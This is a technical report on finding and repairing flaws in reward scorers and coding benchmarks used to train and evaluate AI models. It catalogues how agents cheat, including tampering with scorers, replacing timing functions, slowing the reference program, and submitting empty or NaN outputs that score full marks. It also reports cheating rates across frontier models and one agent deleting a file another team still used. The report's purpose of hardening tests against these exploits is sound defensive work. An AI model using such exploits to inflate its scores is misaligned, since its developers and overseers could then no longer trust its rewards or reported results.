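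None of the four versions changes the size of the arrays, so they cannot detect many boundary and indexing faults. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the sizes fixed because tuning a kernel to one size is a legitimate way to make it fast. One kernel with a loop written for exactly 64 channels ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. If a kernel will only ever run at one size, a missing bounds check that matters only at other sizes does no harm. Part of what Du and colleagues count as a weakness therefore reflects a disagreement about whether the task requires kernels to handle other sizes.

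Some wrong kernels still passed the new tests. Zhang and colleagues had two language models inspect 453 fast kernels that had passed. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review classified four of those as cheats. One of the four averages a quantity over a table of about a billion random entries, but multiplies each entry by the label for its row instead of its column. Each label occurs equally often either way, so the average hardly changes. An input in which rows with positive labels had larger entries would expose the error.

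It is less clear whether another of the four is faulty. This kernel multiplies the numbers in a row one after another, stops when the running product rounds to zero, and fills the rest of the row with zeros. Zero times any finite number is zero, so its output is wrong only if an infinity or a NaN comes later in the row. By the witness rule, stopping early is a fault only if the task allows such inputs.

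Du and colleagues also tested a fuzzer they had reconstructed from Sarkar's work. It detected 86.2 percent of the combined pool but rejected correct kernels 107 times, because its largest inputs were above the ceiling. They describe this as a failure of the published method, but the reconstruction may be at fault, since it drew numbers across six orders of magnitude. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, describes a fuzzer that mainly varies array sizes, using both ordinary sizes and boundary values such as 1, 3 and 1,025, and compares the results with a 64-bit reference. In Sarkar's companion study, the default inputs lie between −10 and 10. Du and colleagues had already made a similar mistake with KernelBench-Verified, when they guessed inputs far larger than its published ones and saw correct kernels fail. They also write that no code was available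 for Sarkar's fuzzer, although Sarkar's paper links to it.

Sarkar's own results are better but rest on few examples. The fuzzer caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones, but a fuzzer that misses 28 percent of faults would still catch all nine about 5 percent of the time. Sarkar also reports that an ordinary check with one fixed size passed all nine faulty kernels. This is surprising because one of them computes GELU without its factor of 0.5, and KernelBench's tolerance would catch the doubled output on ordinary inputs.

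The most effective remedy was to choose inputs by measurement. Du and colleagues recorded which inputs exposed which faults, then picked the input that exposed the most, then the one that exposed the most of the remainder, and so on. As a fairer test, they also chose inputs using half of each task's faults and scored them on the other half. These results cover the 7,384 faults in single tasks:

| Inputs per task | All faults detected | Held-out faults detected |
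|---|---|---|
| Five official random inputs | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| One chosen input | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| Two chosen inputs | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Three chosen inputs | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Five chosen inputs | 100.0% | 96.6% |

The best pair was usually one ordinary random input and one designed to expose a particular weakness. The ordinary input is needed because 90 faults showed up only on ordinary random inputs. For example, if an input is mostly zeros, a kernel that reads from the wrong position usually reads another zero, which hides the fault.

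The held-out column better estimates how well the tests detect new faults, but its figures are still somewhat too high. This is because the same rules produced both halves, and the team counted a fault only if one of the inputs they had tried exposed it.

### What a test writer needs to know

Designing the second input takes some insight, and Du and colleagues tested what kind of information helps. They took 1,154 faults in 30 tasks that had survived all the official inputs, and asked a language model to write inputs that would expose them. Only the instructions varied:

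| Information given | Faults exposed |
|---|---|
| None (the reconstructed fuzzer) | 21.6% |
| A warning that the tests may miss subtle bugs | 42.9% |
| The types of fault, and how large inputs can safely be | 61.0% |
| Examples of the planted faults in the code | 57.3% |

The warning and the examples can be compared most directly, because the model wrote one set of inputs per task with each. Showing the model ten actual faults raised the share of faults exposed by about 14 points over the warning. Du and colleagues conclude that the list of fault types is more useful than the faults themselves, because the model fits its inputs too closely to the examples it sees. They may be right, but the list led by less than 4 points, and that could be because the model wrote more sets of inputs per task with it. Either way, the list is easier to reuse, because someone testing a different scorer can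 apply it without planting faults first.

### What a mutation score cannot show

A mutation score depends on which faults the tester planted. In Du and colleagues' pool, the rule that turns a plus into a minus produced 1,173 of the 7,384 faults, and KernelBench caught 94 percent of those. If all six types of fault had counted equally, the overall miss rate would have been 28 percent instead of 17. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) lists dependence between mutants as a known limit of the method. The scores are most useful for comparing two checks on the same faults and for finding types of fault that a check misses entirely.

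Planted faults may also differ from real ones. *CodeAssay* cites evidence that tests which detect more mutants also detect more real faults. But *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) cites a study in which this relationship weakened sharply after accounting for the number of tests. As a small check on realism, Du and colleagues asked a language model to write optimized kernels for 60 tasks. Of the three that were wrong, one did not compile and the other two had faults of types already on the list.

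The larger problem for a scorer is that a mutation score counts all faults equally, while an optimizer is more likely to find the ones that raise its score. Faster kernels score higher. Skipping a barrier or a bounds check, or computing with half the digits, can save time, but changing a plus to a minus doesn't. KernelBench also misses these time-saving types of fault most often, so 16.9 percent probably understates the risk. Testers can correct for this by recording the score of each surviving mutant and examining the highest-scoring ones first.

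Many of the exploits in earlier sections also do not resemble small changes to a correct program. Changing one symbol does not turn a working kernel into one that checks for the benchmark's array size, or a careful answer into a blank page. The hand checks are therefore still needed when the mutation score is high.

Some faults leave the output correct, so no choice of inputs can reveal them. A kernel may call a library function to do the work it was supposed to do itself, or it may finish its work after the timer has stopped. Li and colleagues look for the first kind of fault by replacing the library function's result with random noise while the kernel runs. If the final output changes, the kernel was relying on that function.

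## Searching for exploits with an optimizer before training starts

Before training starts, a tester can run an optimizer against the scorer to look for exploits. The optimizer concentrates on outputs that score well, as the later training run will, whereas random tests are spread across all the inputs a generator can produce. Ray's policy-gradient experiment with planted bugs did this on a very small scale.

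Even a crude search can find a flaw that nobody thought of. Suppose a search on the original toy scorer starts with the answers 12, 25 and 70, whose average error is 0.4. At each step it deletes whichever answer lowers `err` the most. Deleting the 70 brings the error down to 0.225, deleting the 25 to 0.2, and deleting the 12 to zero, so the search ends at a blank output that gets full marks. But a search guided by `err` would miss the NaN flaw. NaN is not less than 0.4, so the search would discard a candidate with that error even though the scorer gives it a reward of 1. Testers should therefore record the final score of every candidate, including the discarded ones.

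An attack also avoids most of the oracle problem. If an attacker earns full marks without doing the task, the score is wrong, and the tester doesn't have to work out the right one. The tester still has to check that the attacker cheated. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told three leading models to find shortcuts through 1,968 command-line tasks. A language-model judge classed 75 percent of the 4,848 passing attempts as cheating and the rest as legitimate solutions. The attackers found at least one exploit in 323 of the tasks, or 16 percent.

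### Attack, repair and an honest check

An attacker that already gets full marks can't raise its score by searching further, so one exploit can hide others. One task in that audit had three unrelated exploits, so fixing one would have left the other two.

Zhong and colleagues therefore built a loop of three AI agents. The attacker tries to earn full marks without doing the task. It gets up to three tries per round, and later tries can use summaries of earlier failures. When a try succeeds, the fixer edits the scorer to reject that exploit. An honest solver then attempts the task. If its solution passes, the loop keeps the patch. Otherwise, the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong. Without this check, the fixer could block every exploit by writing a scorer that rejects everything. The loop stops when all three tries in a round fail, or after ten rounds of attack.

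The loop finds and fixes more exploits when fixers working on different tasks share their patches to common code, and when the attacker can read the scorer's code, which a model in training normally cannot. On one KernelBench task, the score was the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. An attacker that had read the code slowed down the reference and got a reported speedup of 93,862×. A stronger model without access to the code did not find this exploit in 49 attempts.

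### Ten benchmarks under attack

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe BenchJack, an automated attacker released in May 2026. Several of them had worked on the Berkeley audit of eight benchmarks mentioned earlier. BenchJack directs a coding agent, Claude Code, through three stages. The agent first maps how a benchmark computes its scores and where the tested system's output enters that process. It then looks for known types of flaw. Finally, it writes and runs an exploit, studies the tasks where the exploit failed, and improves it. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official program and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

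BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits scored between 90 and 100 percent on nine of them without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, they got full marks on 300 of 903 tasks.

Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes, which correspond to this report's terms as follows:

| Flaw | Kind |
|---|---|
| The agent and the scorer share an environment | Tampering |
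| The scorer runs code that the agent supplied | Tampering |
| The scorer trusts results that the agent could have altered | Tampering |
| The agent has permissions it does not need | Makes tampering easier |
| The scorer matches text too loosely | Scoring logic |
| The scorer skips checks or treats errors as passes | Scoring logic |
| The agent can reach the reference answers | Leaked answers |
| The agent's text can give orders to a judge model | Manipulation of the judge |

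Tampering was the main exploit on eight benchmarks. On the other two, the main exploit combined leaked answers with a flaw in the scoring logic. Tampering was more common partly because BenchJack looks for the highest total score, and a tampering flaw often breaks every task at once, while many scoring flaws affect only one.

Some of the scoring flaws involve degenerate inputs of kinds covered earlier. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, treated an empty list of test results as a pass. When the grading code in MLE-bench, which is based on machine-learning contests, hit an error, it recorded no score, and later code did not treat the missing score as a failure. Part of NetArena, a network-administration benchmark, compared the number of faults at each step with the number at the previous step and started the count at infinity, so the first step always looked like an improvement. A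 hand check or a property test could have found all three flaws, but neither method is likely to find tampering, because both submit outputs to the scorer and do not act in its environment.

### Why one round of patching is not enough

Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones:

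| Benchmark | Tasks exploited at first | After one patch and a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

Only the first four fell by more than half. On AgentBench, the patch protected all 300 tasks that the first exploit had broken, and the second attack broke 135 others.

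Further rounds on those four benchmarks brought each below 10 percent within three rounds, and WebArena and OSWorld to zero. The best predictor of whether patches held was whether the scorer read data that the agent could not alter. In several of the other benchmarks, the agent and scorer ran in the same environment, and an agent with full control of it could get around each new check.

Once most routes to tampering were closed, simple scoring flaws became the easiest to exploit. The second exploit on WebArena gave the same answer to every task, a list of common short answers. OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, includes some impossible tasks that an agent should refuse. After the patch required agents to take three actions before refusing, the second exploit waited three times and then refused, which passed 29 tasks.

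BenchJack's loop has no honest solver, so its results do not show how many correct solutions the patched benchmarks would reject. At least one patch rejected correct solutions. MLE-bench originally awarded a gold medal for reaching a cutoff, but the patched version required a score above it. In one contest the cutoff is 1.0, a perfect score, so an honest solution can no longer win gold there.

### Hardening KernelBench

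Zhong and colleagues ran their loop on KernelBench's 100 simplest tasks, which all use the same scoring code. Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak Google model, was both attacker and fixer. The researchers then tested the scorer for one of the tasks, matrix multiplication, with two stronger models that could not see the scorer's code. In one test the models carried out 15 exploits that other people had published, and in another they devised their own. An attack counted as successful if the scorer accepted the kernel and reported a speedup of at least 12×.

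| Scorer | Published exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Own exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Own exploits, Claude Opus 4.7 | Honest kernels accepted, Gemini / Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 61% | 98% / 90% |
| Round 5 | 5% | 0% | 2% | 0% / 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 2% | 98% / 92% |
| Final | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Final, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% / 92% |

The final scorer blocked every attack, but it also rejected every honest kernel. To save time, the loop had used KernelBench's reference program in place of an honest solver. The example in the task instructions uses the standard PyTorch function for compiling custom kernels, but the reference program never calls that function. The reference therefore still passed after the fixer blocked the function along with the exploits.

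The fixer solved this by relaxing two checks after it was shown an honest kernel that the scorer had rejected. The final scorer then accepted nearly all honest kernels and still blocked every attack. The same change at round 5 raised Gemini's success rate with its own exploits from 0 to 61 percent, so much of the scorer's apparent strength at that stage had come from rejecting everything. An attack success rate therefore means little without the acceptance rate for honest work.

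The 12× threshold also excludes smaller gains. The softmax kernel with the wrong block size, which KernelBench scored at 1.741×, would not have counted as a successful attack, even though a training algorithm would still reward it.

Results on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where a language model did act as the honest solver, were more modest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 39.2 to 16.7 percent when it used its own exploits, and from about 50 to 39 percent when it used published ones. The share of its honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1 to 65.2 percent. In a task about repairing a statistical model, the fixer added a test that also rejected some reasonable repairs. Other rejections may have been correct, since an honest attempt can still fail to solve the task.

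Some tasks have no adequate patch. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the scorer cannot detect whether the agent overwrote the file.

### Writing tests from submissions that pass

Another approach is to examine what models submit without being told to cheat. *TestJack*, released in October 2026, does this for coding benchmarks. An AI agent reads a submission that passed, lists the task's requirements and writes tests for any that the submission seems to violate. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes and the submission fails. A second agent then checks that the task description requires the tested behaviour, so that a submission does not fail just for differing from the reference.

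Leading models made 8,862 submissions to five benchmarks, and 4,487 passed. TestJack found a violation in 1,545 of the passing submissions, or 34.4 percent. Counting these as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6 to 33.2 percent. The share of passing submissions with a violation was 7.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests from real software projects, and 43.5 percent on DeepSWE, which uses new tests written specifically to avoid such weaknesses.

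Many of these violations were oversights, but some submissions clearly exploited the tests. In one task, compressed data had to be smaller than a baseline, and the tests compared only the lengths. One submission cut off the end of the compressed data whenever it was too long, which made it unreadable.

Auditing every submission is expensive, so a cheaper version audits up to three random submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on the others. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4 percent of the violations that the full audit found, at 15.4 percent of the cost. But the full audit confirmed only 49.2 percent of the submissions it rejected, mostly because the task descriptions were ambiguous. Using the full audit as a reward function without further review would therefore be risky.

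SWE-ABS, an older method that writes its extra tests without using any submissions, found only 9.9 percent of the violations. This comparison favours TestJack, because violations are defined by TestJack's own full audit. Even so, TestJack's first step, which also writes tests without using submissions, found only 13.4 percent. Before a training run, a tester could collect a few hundred submissions from the model, audit the ones that pass, and add the tests that survive review.

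### How readily training finds a flaw

A flaw that a determined attacker can exploit may still go unused in training. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a testbed with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each problem has a flawed scorer and a secure one, so the gap between their rewards measures exploitation. The problem descriptions also contain hints that make it possible to deduce the flaws.

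The team trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters against the flawed scorers, using many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Part of that gap came from genuine but faulty solutions that passed weak tests.

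The team then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of cases and Qwen fewer than 5 percent. Since models that are about equally able to find exploits can differ this much in how often they use them unprompted, slow learning by one model is weak evidence that a scorer is safe for another.

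Current models also differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, tests 20 models as agents on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

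These rates cover more than exploiting scorers. In one of the tracker's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. The rates also describe finished models, some of which may have learned during training not to cheat. They do not predict what a model would learn from a scorer that rewards cheating.

Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that the strictest warnings against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although stricter prompts increased cheating in four models. An attacker model should have explicit instructions to exploit flaws, since an ordinary prompt may reveal only the flaws the model is inclined to use.

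An exploit can also spread once a single agent finds it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which 33 percent of agents cheated when they were told that passing the visible tests was enough and had no earlier work to look at. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Search programs such as AlphaEvolve also show a model earlier high-scoring candidates, so an exploit found once may spread there too.

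### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack is weak evidence that a scorer is robust if the later optimizer is stronger than the attacker. Zhong and colleagues also ran a version of their KernelBench loop in which the attacker could not read the scorer's code and the fixers did not share patches. The attacker stopped trying after two rounds, and the loop classified the scorer as robust. Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61 percent of its attempts, the same rate as against the original scorer.

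The full loop's results show that access to the code can make up for some of this weakness. This access also explains a large difference between the two audits of Terminal-Bench. Attackers without the scoring code found exploits in only 13 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, while BenchJack, which read the code, exploited every Terminal-Bench task it audited.

As with random tests, too few attempts can miss an exploit. If an attacker finds a certain exploit in 1 percent of its attempts, it has a 97 percent chance of missing it in all three tries of a round, in which case the loop stops. Zero successes in 49 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent. The attackers in that test also got no feedback from the hardened scorer, whereas a training algorithm gets a score for every output and can adapt.

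Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacker from the same generation as the model in training will tend to think of the same exploits. This is a good reason to use the strongest available model as the attacker and to repeat the attack when a better one appears. But training can change which exploits a model can find. In EleutherAI's experiments, two models could carry out one type of exploit only after fine-tuning on other types, even though the prompt told them to look for exploits both before and after fine-tuning.

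Testers can measure an attacker's strength by planting exploits for it to find, much as mutation analysis measures a set of tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. An attacker that misses many planted exploits has probably missed real ones too, but finding them all doesn't show that it can find exploits its testers hadn't thought of.

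## Repairing the scorer and monitoring it in use

Once a test or an attack exposes a flaw, the programmer must decide what the scorer should return instead. This is hardest when the score is undefined, as with 0/0, because the formula gives no correct value.

### Choosing a value for an undefined score

Suppose a scorer averages four items, and an output earns 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 on them, for an average of 0.625. If an optimizer can make the last item undefined, for instance by writing a NaN, its new score depends on how the scorer responds:

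| Response | New score | When making an item undefined pays |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the whole output | 0 | Never |
| Give the item the worst score, 0 | 0.6 | Never |
| Give the item a neutral value, 0.5 | 0.725 | When an honest attempt would earn less than 0.5 |
| Drop the item | 0.8 | When an honest attempt would earn less than the average of the rest |
| Halt | None | When no score is better than a low one |

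Dropping items with undefined scores is the most dangerous choice because the optimizer can keep gaining by making more scores undefined. After the item scoring 0.1 is dropped, making the 0.6 item undefined as well raises the average to 0.9, so the optimizer learns to attempt only the items it does best on. Assigning a neutral value of 0.5 has a similar effect on every item where an honest attempt would earn less than that, which may be most items on a hard benchmark.

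The worst score is usually the best choice for an undefined answer, provided that no valid answer can score lower. If a wrong answer loses a point and an undefined one scores 0, a model learns to write NaN whenever it is unsure. Rejecting the whole output also removes this incentive, but then one unreadable answer cancels the credit for all the others. Early in training, this could leave every response in a group with a reward of 0, which gives GRPO no learning signal from that group.

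Halting makes sense when the task or the scorer is at fault, for example because a target is zero or a reference file is missing. An output should never be able to cause a halt. If it can, someone may add code that skips the failed item, which amounts to dropping it.

Dropping a case is safer when the task causes the scoring problem, because the optimizer can't choose which cases disappear. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Nvidia that compares a kernel's running time with a baseline program's time and with the shortest time the hardware allows. The score's denominator can approach zero when the baseline is almost as fast as the hardware allows. When that happens, the benchmark treats the task as solved and accepts no new submissions for it.

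Developers can test how a benchmark scores failed submissions before anyone uses it. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 long engineering tasks for AI agents, each with a minimum score for missing, invalid or rule-breaking submissions. Automatic checks confirm that missing and invalid submissions receive this minimum and that the unchanged starting solution receives its expected score.

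Partial credit can raise the score of a worthless submission. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) scores kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips out of 100, giving 20 points for compiling, 30 for correct results and 50 for speed. A kernel that compiles but gets every case wrong therefore scores 20. Correct kernels still score much higher, so this may do little harm, but anyone who uses the score as a reward should know about it.

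Counting crashes separately from rejections, as Xin did, also shows what to repair. One audited checker returned a verdict on only 87.3 percent of correct answers, but it accepted all of those. Its failures were all parsing errors, so changing its comparison rule would not have helped.

### The repaired toy scorer

The earlier repair of the toy scorer did not check the targets. This version halts if they are unusable and returns 0 if the answers are:

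```python
def reward(p, t):
    if t.shape != (3,) or not np.isfinite(t).all() or (t == 0).any():
        raise ValueError("unusable targets")
    if p.shape != t.shape or not np.isfinite(p).all():
        return 0
    err = np.mean(np.abs(p - t) / np.abs(t))
    return 1 if err <= 0.05 else 0
```

The surrounding code also has to change so that it always passes all three targets and puts a NaN in `p` wherever an answer is missing or unreadable.

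| Answers | Original reward | New reward | Reason for new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2, 19, 41 | 1 | 1 | Average error 0.032 |
| 12, 20, 40 | 0 | 0 | Average error 0.067 |
| none | 1 | 0 | Three answers missing |
| 10 only | 1 | 0 | Two answers missing |
| NaN, 500, −3 | 1 | 0 | One answer not finite |
| 10.5, 21, 42 | 0 | 0 | Rounding |

All three exploits now fail, and the honest answer still passes. The last row is a false negative, which the original scorer also produces. Each answer is exactly 5 percent too high, so the average error is 5 percent and the output should pass. But in floating-point arithmetic, 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 is 0.15000000000000002, and a third of that is slightly more than 0.05.

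### Exact arithmetic as a final check

Python's `Fraction` type gets the last row right if it reads the answers and the limit as text. It stores each number as a ratio of two whole numbers, so it adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides without rounding. The average error comes out as exactly 1/20.

Rational arithmetic can't represent most square roots or logarithms exactly. Interval arithmetic handles these by storing a lower and an upper limit for each number, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up (directed rounding). For example, √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42, so its square lies between 1.9881 and 2.0164. If a scorer requires a value below 2.1, the square passes. If it requires a value of at most 2, the interval doesn't settle the question, and the scorer has to compute more digits or reject the value. A scorer that accepts a value only when the whole interval meets the requirement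 has no false positives from rounding.

Exact checks matter most when a tiny error would invalidate the result, as in a mathematical record. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues proved in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* that ω is below 2.371177. The previous best limit was 2.371339. ω is the exponent that describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size, and the schoolbook method has an exponent of 3.

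The proof depends on an optimization problem with about 7 million parameters, most of them probabilities. Any valid set of parameters proves that ω is at most Ω, provided that

E + M × Ω ≥ 8 log₂ 7,

where E and M are computed from the parameters. A solution that falls short by even 10⁻¹² proves nothing. The team searched for parameters in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, using gradient descent, and then had AlphaEvolve improve the search program.

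They certified the result separately. They rounded the parameters to rational numbers, computed everything except the logarithms exactly, and replaced each logarithm with a rational number rounded in the direction that makes the inequality harder to satisfy. For example, log₂ 7 is about 2.80735 and appears on the right, so it can safely be replaced with 2.8074 but not with 2.8073. Logarithms that increase the left side have to be rounded down. E also includes some maximum values that have no exact formula. The team proved upper limits for these and used the limits instead, which can only make E smaller and so also counts against the claimed bound.

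The calculation also contains undefined values. Some terms multiply a group's weight by an entropy computed from the group's average, and that average is 0/0 when the weight is zero. Dupont and colleagues set these terms to zero. This is safe because the entropy has an upper limit, so the term approaches zero as the weight does. The gain/risk ratio has no such limit, so the same convention would not be safe there.

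An exact check is practical here because it runs once, on the final solution. It would usually be too slow inside the search, since exact fractions can gain digits very quickly. Squaring a fraction roughly doubles its digits, so a simulation that squares a 10-digit number 30 times would produce a number with about 10 billion digits. Interval arithmetic takes much less computation, but its bounds can become too wide to be useful. If x is between 1 and 2, for instance, it puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two x's as unrelated.

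For many scorers, neither method fits the task. A language-model judge has no exact answer to compute, and correct kernels are expected to round. For numerical searches, a reasonable compromise is to score every candidate with a fast scorer and run the exact check only on those that would set a record. For kernels, Gao and colleagues compute the reference answer in 64-bit arithmetic and compare it with the kernel's output, which is usually in 16 or 32 bits.

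### When strictness rejects good answers

A repair can make a scorer too strict. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes rule-based checkers that can reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". According to Gupta and Joshi, the study found that when such checkers accepted a mathematics answer, they were right at least 99 percent of the time, but on average they accepted only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35 to 58 percent of correct answers.

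In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how rejecting correct answers affects training. They collected 226,000 answers that a common mathematics checker had rejected and had two language models mark them again. Both models judged 87,000 of them to be correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The 87,000 are 38.5 percent of the rejected answers but probably nearer 10 percent of all correct answers, because the sample came from about a million responses.

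During reinforcement learning, the false negatives kept the model from learning from some of its correct answers. Early in training, the checker rejected every response to 50 percent of the questions, while the language models rejected every response to only 35 percent. For the 15 percent that made up the difference, every response in the group was scored as a failure, so GRPO gave the model no training signal.

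Xu and colleagues then trained a small model, TinyV, to give a second opinion whenever the checker rejects an answer. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 51.8 to 54.5 percent and increased training compute by 6 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, which the team had built from questions whose answers are hard to check. The training questions were also known to cause false negatives, so the gain on ordinary questions may be smaller.

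Training against a narrow parser can also give a model odd habits. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English.

False positives still seem to do more harm than false negatives. In a code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, random errors left only 30 percent of the true training signal. The trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a model trained without errors. The difference between the two error types is small, but these errors were random, and false positives that a model can trigger reliably do far more damage.

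This is a reason to be cautious about second opinions. A model that reviews only rejections can never remove a false positive, but it can add some, and Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false-positive rate is unreported. They also note that in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a model trained against a fine-tuned judge began to exploit it after about 450 steps. It is safer to convert equivalent answers to the same form before comparing them. For example, removing stray spaces and full stops would prevent most of math-verify's false rejections without accepting any wrong answers.

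Loosening a numerical check can also let degenerate outputs pass again. CANN Bench first checks each output's relative error, which can be huge for a correct kernel when the true value is close to zero. If only these near-zero values fail, the benchmark instead counts absolute errors and compares the count with that of an ordinary processor using the same precision. In bf16, an error counts only if it exceeds 2⁻¹⁶ (about 0.000015). The largest correct output in KernelBench's softmax task is 0.000004, so a table of zeros would pass the numerical check under these published thresholds. It would fail in 32-bit format, where the threshold is about 10⁻⁹. SOL-ExecBench separately rejects an output of all zeros unless the reference is trivial too.

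Every repair needs tests with both correct and wrong answers. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a test that submitted 400 valid variations and 800 invalid ones to a set of scorers. The scorers wrongly rejected six valid outputs, or 1.5 percent. All six described a correct surface with a different mesh of small flat pieces. An overall error rate can hide frequent failures on one kind of answer. The scorers accepted all 376 valid structured-data outputs, so the six rejections came from the remaining 24, a rate of 25 percent.

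### Impossible scores

Testing before use can't cover everything, so someone has to monitor the scores during use. The easiest warning sign to detect automatically is a score that beats a known limit. SOL-ExecBench and CANN Bench both estimate the shortest possible running time for each task from the amount of arithmetic and data movement it needs. They flag any kernel that appears to run faster.

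Both benchmarks use the same formula. If B is the baseline's time, H the hardware limit and T the submission's time, the speed score is

(B − H) / ((T − H) + (B − H)).

It is 0.5 for a kernel as fast as the baseline and 1 for a kernel at the hardware limit. Gao and colleagues leave scores above 1 uncapped so that reviewers can see them, and they write that the formula remains well-defined beyond the limit. But the denominator can reach zero there if the baseline takes less than twice the minimum time. With H at 50 microseconds and B at 60, the scores are:

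| Running time | 60 | 50 | 45 | 41 | 40 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Undefined | −1 |

A single faked time of 41 microseconds could dominate an average. The benchmark should withhold any score that beats its calculated limit until someone has reviewed it. Some of these scores may be legitimate, because SOL-ExecBench calculates the limit from the sizes of the arrays and ignores their contents, so a kernel that exploits repeated values could beat it.

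### What two benchmarks caught

Lin and colleagues ran AI agents on all of SOL-ExecBench's problems, and checks during execution, together with a language model that read the code, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent:

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computing with reduced precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Running work where the timer does not measure it | 100 | 2.5% |
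| Returning a saved result | 67 | 1.6% |
| Others | 29 | 0.7% |

Reduced precision was the most common exploit in the table and the only one whose definition is open to interpretation. A kernel that computes in 16 bits and converts the result to 32 is faster but less accurate. Some tasks don't need the extra precision, so the benchmark allows it to be reduced if the input and output formats match and the results stay within a tight tolerance.

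CANN Bench has similar defences. Each kernel runs in its own process and must return real data, because some submissions return an object that postpones the calculation until after the timer stops. A kernel gets credit for speed only if measurements show that it did the work on the chip. Each task has 80 hidden test cases and 20 public ones, which must include infinities, NaNs and values at the edge of the number format. The benchmark can also repeat a test with fresh inputs to catch kernels that reuse saved results, but this is off by default. When the paper appeared in July 2026, the leaderboard that will run the hidden cases had not opened.

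Cole and colleagues audited every trial on their leaderboard in November 2026. Fourteen models had each attempted the 26 tasks eight times, giving 2,912 trials. Language models read all of them, and people checked every exploit included in the count. The team found deliberate attempts to exploit the scoring in 38 trials (1.3 percent). Eight of these trials had earned some reward, and the team set their scores to zero. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points, and no ranks changed.

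No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. Of the eight attempts that earned a reward, six were design programs that returned stored example parts instead of building new ones from drawings, and three of those six scored no better than the task's baseline.

The 1.3 percent and 14.5 percent figures are not directly comparable. Agents on SOL-ExecBench could submit repeatedly to the real scorer and build on earlier successes, while agents on OWE-Bench never saw the hidden tests. Cole and colleagues also counted only actions whose purpose was clear from the commands, which would exclude many cases of reduced precision.

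### Watching a training run

An exploit can take over a training run faster than people can read its outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs against a language-model judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, which took over within about 170 steps. The training code should count empty, NaN, unreadable and unusually short outputs at every step. If each step produces 1,000 outputs and 5 are normally empty, 20 empty outputs would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million steps. The code should also flag sudden jumps in reward, which may come from an exploit or from real learning.

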